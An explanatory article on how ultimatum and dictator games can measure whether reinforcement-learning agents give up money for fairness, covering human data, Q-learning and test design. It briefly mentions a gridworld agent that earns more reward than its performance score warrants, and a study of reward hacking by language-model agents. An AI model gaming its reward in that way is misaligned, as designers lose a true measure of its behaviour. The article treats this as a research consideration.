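# Measuring how reinforcement-learning agents trade money against fairness in economic games

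## The two games, what people do in them, and how a learning agent plays

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining experiment. A proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. In the dictator game, one player splits the sum and the other has no say. Economists have used the two games for decades to see how much money people will give up for a fair division. In 2020 the philosopher Julia Haas proposed something similar for reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which choices earn the most numerical reward. Other researchers have since had artificial agents play games of this kind.

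Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent is the proposer in an ultimatum game over 10 dollars, and it offers 5. The offer alone doesn't show whether the agent values fairness, because a money-only agent, whose reward is only its own payoff in the game, would also offer 5 if its partner had rejected every smaller offer. To interpret the offer, it helps to know what players who care only about money should do, what people actually do, and how the agent learned to offer 5.

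### The prediction for players who care only about money

We can solve a single round, with offers in whole dollars, by starting with the responder's choice, which comes last. A responder offered 3 dollars chooses between 3 dollars and nothing, so she accepts. She accepts 1 dollar for the same reason, but at an offer of zero she has no reason to prefer accepting or rejecting. A proposer who foresees this keeps as much as he can, offering 1 dollar, or nothing if he expects her to accept even that. The dictator has nobody's reaction to foresee, so he keeps all 10 dollars.

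The argument assumes that the proposer is sure of the responder's motives, and it depends on a particular notion of a solution. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every possible split is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing plans alone. Suppose the responder's acceptance threshold, the smallest share she will accept, is 5 dollars. The proposer's best reply is to offer 5, so the threshold costs her nothing because she never has to turn money down. The textbook solution rules this out by also requiring subgame perfection, which means that her plan must be one she would carry out at every point the game could reach, including after an offer of 2 dollars. A responder who cares only about money would accept the 2 dollars, so her threat to refuse them is empty. An agent that only learns from what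 happened in earlier rounds does not reason this way, and it is an open question which of the many equilibria it ends up near.

### What people offer and what they refuse

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first ultimatum experiment, which used sums between 4 and 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, give the results. In the first session, 21 proposers offered 37% of the sum on average, and the most common offer, made by seven of them, was exactly half. When the game was repeated a week later with players who now had some experience, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

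The rejections are stronger evidence against the standard prediction than the generous offers are. A proposer may make a generous offer only because she fears rejection, but a responder who turns down 1.20 marks out of 4, as one did in the first session, gives up money that she can't earn back in a single round. Economists had usually assumed that players are both rational and selfish. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) argue that the game is evidence against the assumption of selfishness, not against game theory as such. The theory requires a player to rank the possible outcomes consistently, but not by her own share. Researchers have to guess people's rankings from their choices, whereas the designer of a learning agent specifies its reward (how to include fairness in that reward is discussed later).

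Later experiments strengthened the evidence. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003; journal version 2004), a meta-analysis, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The median sum was 10 dollars, so the game that opened this discussion is typical. Going from the smallest stake in the data to the largest, which was 17.6% of a country's yearly income per head, lowered the average offer by less than 6 percentage points. Responders rejected offers less often when more was at stake.

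An average of 40% doesn't show how individual offers are distributed, and Oosterbeek and colleagues had only averages to work with. Falk's slides collect 875 offers from several experiments. Of these, 71% lie between 40% and 50% of the sum, and under 4% fall below 20%. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, and that acceptance drops towards zero quite quickly once offers fall below 20%.

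Given these facts, the human proposer's generosity seems profitable. The acceptance rates in the table below are invented, but they roughly follow the pattern that Güth and Kocher describe.

| Offer out of 10 dollars | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer keeps if she accepts | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 35% | 8 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 4.90 |
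| 4 | 95% | 6 | 5.70 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.00 |

Against these responders, a proposer with no interest in fairness should offer 4, or 5 if they are slightly more likely to reject low offers. Güth and Kocher conclude the same from real rejection rates, finding that a proposer earns the most by offering either an equal split or around 40%. So an agent rewarded only for money should learn to make near-equal offers when it plays against people or programs built to respond like them.

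### Why dictators give less

The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the veto. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, used it to test whether a taste for fairness alone could explain ultimatum offers. If it could, proposers should give the same amount whether or not the other player can refuse. They ran both games with and without real payment. With payment, the results of the two games differed significantly, and the most common gift in the dictator game, by Falk's account, was zero. A second cluster of dictators still gave about half. Doubling the sum did not change the results. Without payment, the difference between the games disappeared, which is a good reason not to take a human benchmark from an unpaid questionnaire.

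The usual figures for dictators come from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, in which 64% gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one re-analysis, by Zhang and Ortmann, who found Engel's results robust with one important exception. They disagreed with how he had coded experiments that let the dictator take money from the other player as well as give it, and in their analysis that option had a sizeable effect. In *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020) analysed the raw data of 53 studies, with 15,016 individual decisions, and found that women give 4 percentage points more than men. The gap between the two games is much larger, at about 12 points, comparing Engel's average with that of Oosterbeek and colleagues.

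The obvious explanation for those 12 points is fear of rejection, and a 1995 experiment by Bolton and Zwick, summarised by Falk, supports it. They kept the order of moves from the ultimatum game but changed what a rejection does. In their "impunity game", a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share while the proposer keeps his, so she can protest but can't punish him. In the last five rounds, every offer matched the money-only prediction. Bolton and Zwick also tested whether proposers were generous because the experimenter could see their choices. Hiding those choices made little difference to ultimatum offers, but anonymity seems to matter more for dictators. When Hoffman, McCabe and Smith made sure that nobody could trace a decision to a person, about 70% of dictators gave nothing.

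Subtracting a dictator offer from an ultimatum offer isolates the strategic part only when the same player, human or artificial, plays both games. The averages of 28 and 40 come from different people in different laboratories, so the difference between them does not measure strategy. Proposers also vary in how much of their offer is strategic. It can be none of the offer, if the proposer would give half in either game, or all of it, if the proposer gives nothing as a dictator and 4 dollars under threat of a veto.

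### Which people

Most of these figures describe students. Of the 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, 28 came from the United States, and 64% came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, and the results in Falk's table vary far more. The average offer was 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon and 58% in Lamalera, Indonesia.

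Responders differed as much as proposers. The Tsimané of Bolivia received offers averaging 37% and rejected none out of 70. Among the Gnau of Papua New Guinea the average offer was almost the same, 38%, and responders rejected 10 out of 25. A money-only agent that learned to propose among the Tsimané would presumably drift towards very low offers, and the same agent among the Gnau would not. (The Machiguenga, for their part, rejected only one of 21 offers, low as these were, so a proposer there had little to fear from offering a quarter.)

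The cause of the variation is less clear. Henrich's team found that offers rise with a society's exposure to markets. Oosterbeek and colleagues found regional differences in how responders behave but not in what proposers offer, and with one exception they could not link those differences to the cultural traits they tested. They also warn against reading much into comparisons of single cities. One study found that Americans offered more than Japanese, another found the reverse, and nobody knows how much cities within a country differ, such as Pittsburgh and New York. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) compares the two games directly, using 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results. It was less likely to find a significant difference between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts in countries with less developed economies. If that is right, the fear-of-rejection explanation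 fits rich countries best. The finding is consistent with Engel's result that dictators in less developed societies give more, but harder to reconcile with that of Henrich's team, who found that dictators' gifts also rise with exposure to markets.

Anyone who reports that an agent "plays like a human" should therefore name the population they are comparing it with, because an offer of 26% would be stingy from a student in Pittsburgh but ordinary from a Machiguenga farmer.

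Trained agents also differ from human players in experience. Three quarters of the results in the meta-analysis come from people playing their first or only round, and inexperienced players offer more. A trained agent may have played a hundred thousand rounds before anyone records its offer.

### One round of Q-learning

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with none of this knowledge. At each step it is in a *state*, which is the information it can use to choose an *action*. After acting, it receives a numerical *reward* and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions in each state. The proposer in a 10-dollar game needs only one state ("10 dollars to divide") and has eleven actions, the offers from 0 to 10. The responder's state is the offer, and its actions are to accept or reject. If the agents are money-only, each one's reward is the number of dollars it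 receives.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the simplest ways to get from such experience to a policy. The agent keeps a table of *Q-values*. Each one is its current estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. The term "max Q(s′, a′)" is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The *learning rate* α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one round later counts relative to a reward now.

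Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 has offered 3 dollars many times. It earned 7 dollars when partners accepted and nothing when they refused, and its Q-value for offering 3 is now 5.0. It has also offered 5 dollars about thirty times, always with success, which has raised the Q-value for that offer from zero to 4.8. The agent offers 3 once more, and the responder rejects it, so the reward is 0. If the game ends there, there is no next state and the term with γ drops out, so the Q-value changes by 0.1 × (0 − 5.0) = −0.5, to 4.5. Because 4.5 is below 4.8, an agent that always picks the offer with the highest Q-value will offer 5 in the next round.

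A single refusal led the agent to offer 5 dollars, although its reward had nothing to do with fairness. With a learning rate of 0.5, the same refusal would have cut the estimate to 2.5, and one acceptance after that would have raised it back to 4.75. The higher the learning rate, the more the latest round changes the estimate.

The discount factor γ affects the Q-values once rounds follow one another. If γ is 0.9 and each round leads to another just like it, the Q-values include future rewards and are therefore larger, at 50 for offering 3 and 49.8 for offering 5. When an offer of 3 is rejected, the new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45, the correction is again −0.5, and the agent again switches to 5. As long as the next round looks the same whatever the agent offered, γ adds the same amount to every Q-value without changing their order. It can change the agent's choice only when the current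 offer affects the next round's state, for example because the partner remembers it.

On the acceptance rates in the table above, an offer of 4 earns the most, 5.70 dollars a round. But suppose the agent has tried it only twice and both partners accepted. Its Q-value has risen from zero to 0.6 and then to 1.14, still far below 4.8. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would never learn that offering 4 earns more. To avoid this, designers add *exploration*. In the most common scheme, the agent picks an action at random in a small fraction of rounds and follows its table in the rest. If that fraction is one in ten, each of the eleven offers gets a random trial about once every 110 rounds. Raising the value of offering 4 above 5 would take about eighteen more trials on average, or about 2,000 rounds. Someone who stopped the training after 500 rounds would most likely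 see an agent that steadily offers half because it had hardly tried anything else, not because of fairness or because partners refuse that offer less often.

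## Choosing the game, the partner and the rules

Before training starts, a tester has to choose the game, the number of rounds, the partner and what the agent can observe. These choices determine what she can infer from an offer of 5 dollars. Julia Haas's *Moral Gridworlds* (*Minds and Machines*, 2020) is the first full statement of the test as a model of moral cognition.

### Haas's proposal

A gridworld is a small simulated grid of cells that an agent moves around in. Haas proposed a suite of gridworlds in which agents would learn to respond to moral considerations. In her worked example, which the short companion abstract *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020) also describes, an agent learns to trade monetary profit against fair dealing. The agent plays the ultimatum game with an indefinite horizon, meaning that the interaction goes on for an unspecified time but eventually ends.

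Her model was *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of environments by Leike and colleagues. Each has a reward function, from which the agent learns, and a separate performance function, which measures what the designer cares about. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports scores for one environment, in which a box blocks the direct path to a goal. An agent that pushes the box straight down into a corner, where it stays permanently, earns a reward of 45 but a performance score of 35. An agent that takes a short detour and pushes the box sideways gets 43 on both, so judging by reward alone would favor the first agent.

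The same separation works for money and fairness. In a dictator game over 10 dollars, the reward could be the money the agent keeps, and the performance score could be the smaller of the two payoffs, as a measure of fairness. Keeping everything then earns a reward of 10 and a score of 0, while an equal split earns 5 on both. As long as the score is not part of the reward, the tester can measure how fairly the agent acts when it is trained only to earn money.

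Haas chose the ultimatum game because, unlike most tasks in this field, it supplies a benchmark of human behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed attempts to get ethical behaviour from reinforcement-learning agents and found that research teams rarely used the same test setting. Only the equitable sharing of resources had become common as a type of example. Haas notes that the game appears to track fairness, but that this doesn't mean it explains how fairness works. She thinks the benchmark is enough to begin modelling fairness, and that the gridworld might later help to explain what produces the behaviour. If an agent offers 40%, it has matched a human average, but the tester still has to find out why it made that offer.

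Haas presents her article as a theoretical proposal in its subtitle, and there is no sign that she trained an agent. In their review, Vishwanath and colleagues classified eleven papers as both theoretical and empirical, but Haas's only as theoretical. Her gridworld is a design for an experiment, so it isn't evidence that agents can learn to be fair. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), however, which came out at about the same time, reports experiments in four gridworld versions of the trolley problem and links to the code.

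### Why learning, and how many rewards

Haas's case for learning starts from her view that the human mind constantly attaches value to things, including abstract ones such as equality and justice (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, a report on one of her seminars). If human morality depends on this capacity, a system that learns values from reward might acquire something similar. In *How to make a moral agent*, a Stanford course, Moore and Gottlieb (2026) summarise her as concluding that reinforcement learning is the best approach to making morally aware AI. A later section discusses whether such an agent would have moral cognition.

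Hand-written rules also have practical problems. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) points out that they are hard to define precisely and can contradict one another. For example, an agent told to offer half can't do so exactly if the sum is 7 dollars and it can offer only whole dollars, and half may not be fair if one player did all the work to earn the money. A more basic problem for a tester is that an agent with this rule offers half no matter how much money that costs it, so its offers don't show how much it would give up for fairness.

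An agent that learns still depends on its designer's judgement, because somebody has to write the reward. Vishwanath and colleagues warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods that developers build around their own moral sensitivities.

A designer who wants the agent to learn from fairness as well as money can put both in the same reward or keep them separate. Haas compares what she calls a specification approach with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps separate value estimates for separate goals. She notes that an interest in honesty as a third consideration may be a further reason to choose the multi-objective approach. A single reward requires the designer to decide before training how many dollars fairness and honesty are each worth, whereas three separate estimates can be combined in different proportions afterwards (the section on writing fairness into the reward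 explains how). In a one-round game, the designer can do this without retraining the agent, provided that it has tried every offer often enough.

### Does the test need a grid?

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) objects that moral gridworlds are too simple and support only narrow ethical questions. It recommends richer environments, such as text adventures in which an agent's choices drive the story. This objection is fair if the goal is an agent that recognises moral situations. But measuring a trade-off requires knowing exactly what the agent gives up with each choice, which is far easier in a 10-dollar game than in a text adventure.

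Even a simple grid can obscure how much each choice is worth to the agent. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* lists rewards of 42, 41 and 38 for routes of 8, 9 and 12 steps in the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, so each extra step reduces the reward by one point. Suppose a designer builds a dictator game in the same way. Eleven cells in a row stand for offers from 0 to 10 dollars, and the agent starts next to the cell for 5. It earns one point for each dollar it keeps and loses one for each cell it moves past the cell for 5. Keeping all 10 dollars takes five more steps than giving half, so both choices leave the agent with 5 points, as does every offer in between. An agent that cared only about money would have no reason to prefer keeping everything to splitting equally, and if it gave half, a careless tester could mistake that for fairness. The designer can avoid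 this by placing all the offers at the same distance or by replacing the grid with eleven buttons.

### Ultimatum or dictator game

An agent may make a generous offer in an ultimatum game only to avoid rejection. In a one-round dictator game, a gift earns the giver nothing, so this game tests more directly whether an agent gives up money for a fair division.

The dictator game tests only one price for reducing inequality. Up to the equal split, each dollar the dictator gives away narrows the gap between the two players by 2 dollars, so narrowing it by a dollar costs 50 cents. An ultimatum responder faces a different price at each offer, because rejecting it means giving up the amount offered to remove the whole gap, leaving both players with nothing.

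| Offer rejected, out of 10 dollars | Money the responder gives up | Gap removed | Price per dollar of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |

A responder that rejects 2 dollars out of 10 but accepts 3 is willing to pay 33 cents to remove a dollar of inequality but not 75, assuming that only the size of the gap matters to it. Its acceptance threshold therefore gives a range for the most it would pay, whereas a dictator's gift shows only whether that amount is above or below 50 cents. However, a rejection also takes money from the proposer, so a responder that wanted to punish low offers but was indifferent to inequality itself could have the same threshold.

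### One round or many

Rejecting an offer costs money in a single round, but it can be profitable over several. Suppose a proposer offers 2 dollars until the responder rejects, and 5 dollars in every round after that. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the current one. A responder that always accepts earns 2/(1 − δ) dollars on average. One that rejects the first offer and accepts the rest earns 5δ/(1 − δ). A money-only responder therefore does better by rejecting the first offer whenever 5δ is greater than 2, or δ is above 0.4. With δ at 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and the responder earns an average of 20 dollars by always accepting and 45 by rejecting once.

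In a game with an indefinite horizon, such as Haas's, an agent may reject an offer to get better ones later. The tester can rule this out by using a proposer whose offers don't depend on past rejections. Setting the agent's discount factor to zero would also remove the incentive, but then she would be testing an agent that ignores the future.

When the number of rounds is known, comparing an agent's early responses with its last-round responses can help show why it rejects low offers. If the game above has exactly two rounds, a responder that cares only about money should reject 2 dollars in the first round and accept 5 in the second, because accepting twice would earn it only 4. In the last round it should accept any positive offer, since rejecting one can't raise later offers. If an agent rejects low offers early on but accepts them in the last round, it was probably rejecting them to earn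 more later. If it still rejects them in the last round, it is giving up money for some other reason, or it hasn't learned that the game is about to end. The comparison works only if the agent can observe the round number.

One-round games are the easiest to interpret, as long as they are separate. An agent may play thousands of them in training, and if its partner remembers earlier games, the rounds effectively form one long game.

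### Fixed or alternating roles

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, including Haas, trained agents in a two-dimensional world that draws on Haas's proposal (*Doing the right thing for the right reason*, 2023). The game is about helping rather than dividing money, but it shows the advantage of fixed roles. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, while a short agent can reach only the shrubs and often fails to grasp the fruit. The tall agent can help by picking fruit and dropping it for its partner. Since the short agent never becomes tall, it can't return the favour in kind, which removes one selfish reason for the tall agent to help.

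Alternating roles let a tester compare what an agent offers with what it accepts. An agent that offers 2 dollars but refuses anything below 4 isn't applying one standard of fairness to both players. But alternation can make a fair arrangement look unfair. Suppose two agents take turns as proposer, and each always offers 1 dollar out of 10, which the other accepts. A tester who scores each round separately would record extreme inequality, because every round ends in a 9–1 split, even though each agent has 10 dollars after two rounds. To observe an agent in both roles without turn-taking, the tester can assign its role at random and pair it with a new partner in every round.

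### Who the partner is

With a scripted partner, the tester can work out which offer earns the most money before training begins. Under the invented acceptance rates in the previous section, an offer of $4 earns $5.70 on average and an offer of $5 earns $5.00. An agent that still offers $5 after enough training is therefore giving up an average of 70 cents a round, and the tester can look for the reason.

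A partner that learns makes this calculation much harder, because its acceptance threshold may change as the agent's offers do. Two agents rewarded only for money may settle on an equal split by accident. If the responder rejects a few low offers early on, the proposer may stop making them before the responder has learned to accept them. Learning partners are useful, however, for studying groups. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses them in repeated games to study how behaviour might evolve in a society, given the agents' initial preferences and the payoffs.

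Human partners would be the most realistic, but they are slow. The agent in the previous section needed about 2,000 rounds to learn that offering 4 was better than offering 5, which would take 33 hours at one round a minute. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) replaces the people with a cognitive model of how they play the ultimatum game, which makes training cheaper and faster.

A simpler option is to copy acceptance rates from an experiment, but the choice of population matters. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* presents results for two groups, one of them Kenyan farmers. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, and almost half of the farmers rejected an offer of 30%. A script based on the farmers would accept 3 dollars out of 10 slightly more than half the time, compared with 70% in the invented table.

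### What the agent can observe

An offer of 3 dollars is an equal split of 6 dollars but an unequal split of 10. A responder that observes the offer but not the total can't tell the two cases apart, so if it accepts 3 dollars out of 10, the tester can't conclude that it is indifferent to inequality.

Mao and colleagues deliberately built a similar obstacle into their game. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, but the tall agent can't tell red from yellow, so it has to learn what the short agent needs from the fruit the short agent tries to grasp. The tall agent also sees only nine cells ahead, one behind and five to each side. When the tall agent doesn't help, it may be indifferent, or it may not have recognised that its partner needed anything.

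Giving the agent a memory of past rounds lets it respond to a partner's reputation, but the number of states grows quickly. Each round of a 10-dollar ultimatum game has 22 outcomes, from eleven offers and two responses. A proposer that remembers the last three rounds has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 states and 117,128 Q-values to learn, compared with eleven for a proposer with no memory. With so many values, researchers usually replace the Q-value table with a neural network, and Mao and colleagues gave theirs a memory component.

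Using a network also lets researchers test agents in situations they never met in training. To help, the tall agent sometimes has to cross a strip of desert where no fruit grows, and the wider the desert, the more the tall agent gives up by helping. Mao and colleagues kept some widths only for evaluation, including some larger than any in training. This would not work with a Q-table, because the Q-values for a situation new to the agent are still at their starting values.

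Finally, the agent shouldn't be able to tell what the test is about. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which reuses the *AI Safety Gridworlds* for language models, the prompts contain the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but don't mention goals, rewards or safety. A fairness test should be equally neutral, with buttons labelled "3" and "5" rather than "selfish" and "fair".

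### A test to build

The following test checks whether a proposer gives up money for an equal split when no one can reject its offer. Every game has one round, the agent is always the proposer, and the partners are scripts with no memory. The agent has 10 dollars and eleven buttons, one for each whole-dollar offer from 0 to 10. At the start of each round, the program picks one of four situations at random and shows the agent that situation's number.

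| Situation | What happens to the offer | Best money-only offer | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lenient partner | Partner accepts 2 dollars or more | 2 | 8 |
| 2. Strict partner | Partner accepts 4 dollars or more | 4 | 6 |
| 3. Dictator game | Partner receives it and has no say | 0 | 10 |
| 4. Empty seat | The money disappears | 0 | 10 |

The empty seat tests whether the agent takes the same action in every situation. In the baseline, the agent's reward is the money it keeps, which is zero after a rejection. The program records the partner's payoff separately and does not include it in the reward.

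The agent learns by Q-learning, with a table of 44 Q-values that all start at zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and a random offer in one round out of ten. Each round ends the game, so the discount factor has no effect. In each situation, the agent randomly tries each offer about once every 440 rounds. The dictator game takes the longest to learn. Suppose the agent has settled on giving 1 dollar, with a Q-value close to 9. After n trials, the Q-value of giving nothing is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which first exceeds 9 on the 22nd trial. That takes about 9,700 rounds on average, so after 10,000 rounds of training many agents would still give away a dollar only because they had tried giving nothing too few times. With 50,000 rounds, each offer gets more than 100 random trials in each situation.

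After training, the tester switches off learning and random offers and records one offer in each of the four situations. One is enough because the same table always produces the same offer in a given situation. She should train twenty agents, each with a different random seed, and report all four offers from each agent.

Money-only agents should offer 2 dollars to the lenient partner, 4 to the strict partner, 0 in the dictator game and 0 to an empty seat. If they don't, the program has a fault or the training was too short, and the tester should fix that before changing the reward or bringing in another kind of agent. A new agent that offers 5, 5, 5 and 0 gives up 3 dollars with the lenient partner, 1 with the strict partner and 5 in the dictator game. It earns an average of 6.25 dollars a round instead of 8.50, and its partners receive 5 dollars instead of an average of 2. If it offers 5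 in all four situations, the gift in the dictator game is weak evidence of fairness, since the agent gives just as much to an empty seat. An agent that offers 4, 4, 0 and 0 overpays the lenient partner by 2 dollars. Since it gives nothing in the dictator game, it has probably failed to tell the two partners apart rather than acted out of generosity.

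## What agents learn when money is the only reward

If the partner follows a script, a tester can work out what a money-only agent should offer before she trains one. She usually can't if the partner also learns or the same two agents play repeatedly. She then has to train agents on money alone and see what they do, and often they split the sum equally. Without this baseline, she can't tell how many of the even offers made by agents with a fairness reward would also have been made by agents trained on money alone.

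### Two money-only agents that split equally

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had pairs of Q-learning agents play the ultimatum game over a sum of 1. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and at the same time the responder picks an acceptance threshold from the same three numbers. Each agent's reward is the money it gets. The agents swap roles every round and keep a separate Q-table for each role. The state is the previous round's offer and threshold, so each table has nine states and 27 Q-values. The Q-values start at random numbers between 0 and 1, and each agent picks a random action in 1% of rounds. The researchers let each pair play 100 million rounds, recorded the next 1,000, and averaged the results of 100 pairs.

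With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, most pairs settled on offering 0.5 and accepting nothing less. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.1, the only outcome that lasted was the unfair deal, in which the proposer offers 0.3 and the responder accepts. With both settings at 0.9, the pairs changed strategies erratically and the even split was unstable. With a learning rate of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.1, responders accepted anything, and proposers offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 almost at random. A tester might mistake one of those offers of 0.8 for extraordinary generosity.

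### When refusing pays

The earlier example with offers of 2 and 5 dollars showed that a responder that values only money can gain by refusing once, and the same reasoning applies to these agents. Suppose each agent keeps its role, the proposer offers 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Accepting 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … = 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.0. If the responder refuses once and the proposer then offers 0.5 in every later round, the responder gets nothing now. The later payments are worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.0 when they start next round, or 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.5 today, so refusing is better.

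Refusing once is worth more than accepting forever when 0.5γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 0.3/(1 − γ), that is, when the discount factor γ is above 0.6. At a discount factor of 0.5, accepting forever is worth 0.6 and refusing once is worth 0.5. For any other low offer, the break-even discount factor is the offer divided by 0.5. The table compares this calculation with what Zheng and colleagues found at a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1.

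| Low offer | Accepting it for ever | Refusing once, then 0.5 for ever | Break-even discount factor | Share of unfair outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.2 | close to none |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | about 20% |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.6 | under 20%, in a line of 50 agents |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | about half |

In the last row refusing exactly breaks even, and the fair and unfair outcomes are about equally common. The same thing happens at the other break-even point that the researchers report on. With a low offer of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.12, each outcome again accounts for about half. That is a better match than one would expect from a calculation that ignores the learning rate and assumes that the proposer gives in at once. (Most of these agents alternated roles, but the equations that Zheng and colleagues give for settled Q-values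 treat each role as if it went on for ever. Runs with fixed roles and with random roles gave very similar results.)

By the same calculation, however, a responder that could get 0.8 for ever by refusing once would do even better than with an equal split, since that is worth 7.2. Thresholds of 0.8 die out in these simulations because they hardly ever lead to a deal early in training. The agents also have only three options, and 0.5 is the only one between a low offer and a very generous one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Agents that could also choose 0.4, 0.45 or 0.55 might well settle on a split other than half.

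### How a pair gets stuck

Learning in these pairs has two phases. In the first, which lasts about 60,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agents drop the choices that lose deals or money. Responders give up the threshold of 0.8, because only an offer of 0.8 meets it. Proposers then stop offering 0.8, because responders will accept less. The combination of a 0.3 offer and a 0.5 threshold also disappears, because it earns neither agent anything. By the end of the phase, nearly every round ends in a deal.

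In the second phase, the pairs divide into fair and unfair ones. A proposer that offers 0.5 to a responder that would take 0.3 can lower its offer and still get the deal, so this arrangement doesn't last. Once the offer drops to 0.3, the responder may try a threshold of 0.5, losing that round's money. Some proposers react by offering 0.5, and those pairs settle on the equal split. Others offer 0.3 again, the responder goes back to accepting it, and the pair stays there. A fair pair can also become unfair early on. If the responder accidentally lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, it earns just as much as before, and the proposer may then cut its offer.

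After the early rounds, random actions rarely move a pair from one outcome to the other. An average of 80% fair choices therefore means that roughly four in five pairs always split equally and the rest never do. A tester who trained only one pair and got an equal split could have gotten an unequal one with a different random seed.

The learning rate determines how easily a random refusal disrupts an agreement. Suppose a proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 has settled on offering 0.3. Its Q-value for that offer is 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7.0, and its Q-value for offering 0.5 is 5.0. The responder then refuses once, and the proposer's best option from the next round on is to offer 0.5, worth 5.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Q-value for offering 0.3 becomes 0.9 × 7.0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5.0) = 6.75, still well above 5.0. With a learning rate of 0.9, it becomes 0.1 × 7.0 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.75, so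 a single refusal makes the proposer prefer offering 0.5. Zheng and colleagues derive a general formula for the learning rate above which one random refusal is enough to disrupt the pair, 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ), which gives 0.8 in this example.

Responders can teach proposers by refusing offers, even though one refusal barely changes the Q-value at a learning rate of 0.1, because the proposer remembers the last round. A refusal puts the proposer in a new state ("offered 0.3, threshold was 0.5") with its own Q-values, and it may already have learned to offer 0.5 in that state. In the simulations with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, pairs in that state moved straight to the equal split more than 70% of the time. A proposer with no memory would have no separate Q-values to use after a refusal.

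This memory contains more than a human proposer would know. When a person offers half and the other player accepts, she doesn't find out whether 30% would have been enough. The state of Zheng and colleagues' proposer includes the responder's threshold, so it can immediately identify a lenient responder and the exact share a strict one requires. These percentages therefore can't serve as a baseline for agents that observe only "accepted" or "rejected", and the baseline has to be rerun for them.

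### Who gives in first

In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) found that players in a related model played less fairly when the future carried more weight. That weight, the discount factor, is the chance that another round follows. They simulated populations of proposers and responders in which no individual learns, but strategies that earn more money spread. Both players move at the same time and choose either half or a low amount. Each follows one of four fixed strategies: always choose half, always choose the low amount, copy the other player's last move, or do the reverse of it.

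In a single round, the population ends up unfair. In repeated play, proposers and responders who copy each other can keep out players who always choose the low amount, but only while the discount factor is below a critical value. In their longer simulations, the researchers set the low amount at 0.05. A copying responder starts with a threshold of 0.5, so a proposer who always offers 0.05 earns nothing in the first round. The responder then copies the low offer and accepts 0.05, leaving the proposer 0.95 in each later round. Averaged over the expected length of the game, this proposer earns 0.95 times the discount factor per round, while a copying proposer would earn 0.5. Always offering 0.05 therefore earns more once the discount factor exceeds 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. In the simulations with large populations, fairness drops suddenly at about that point.

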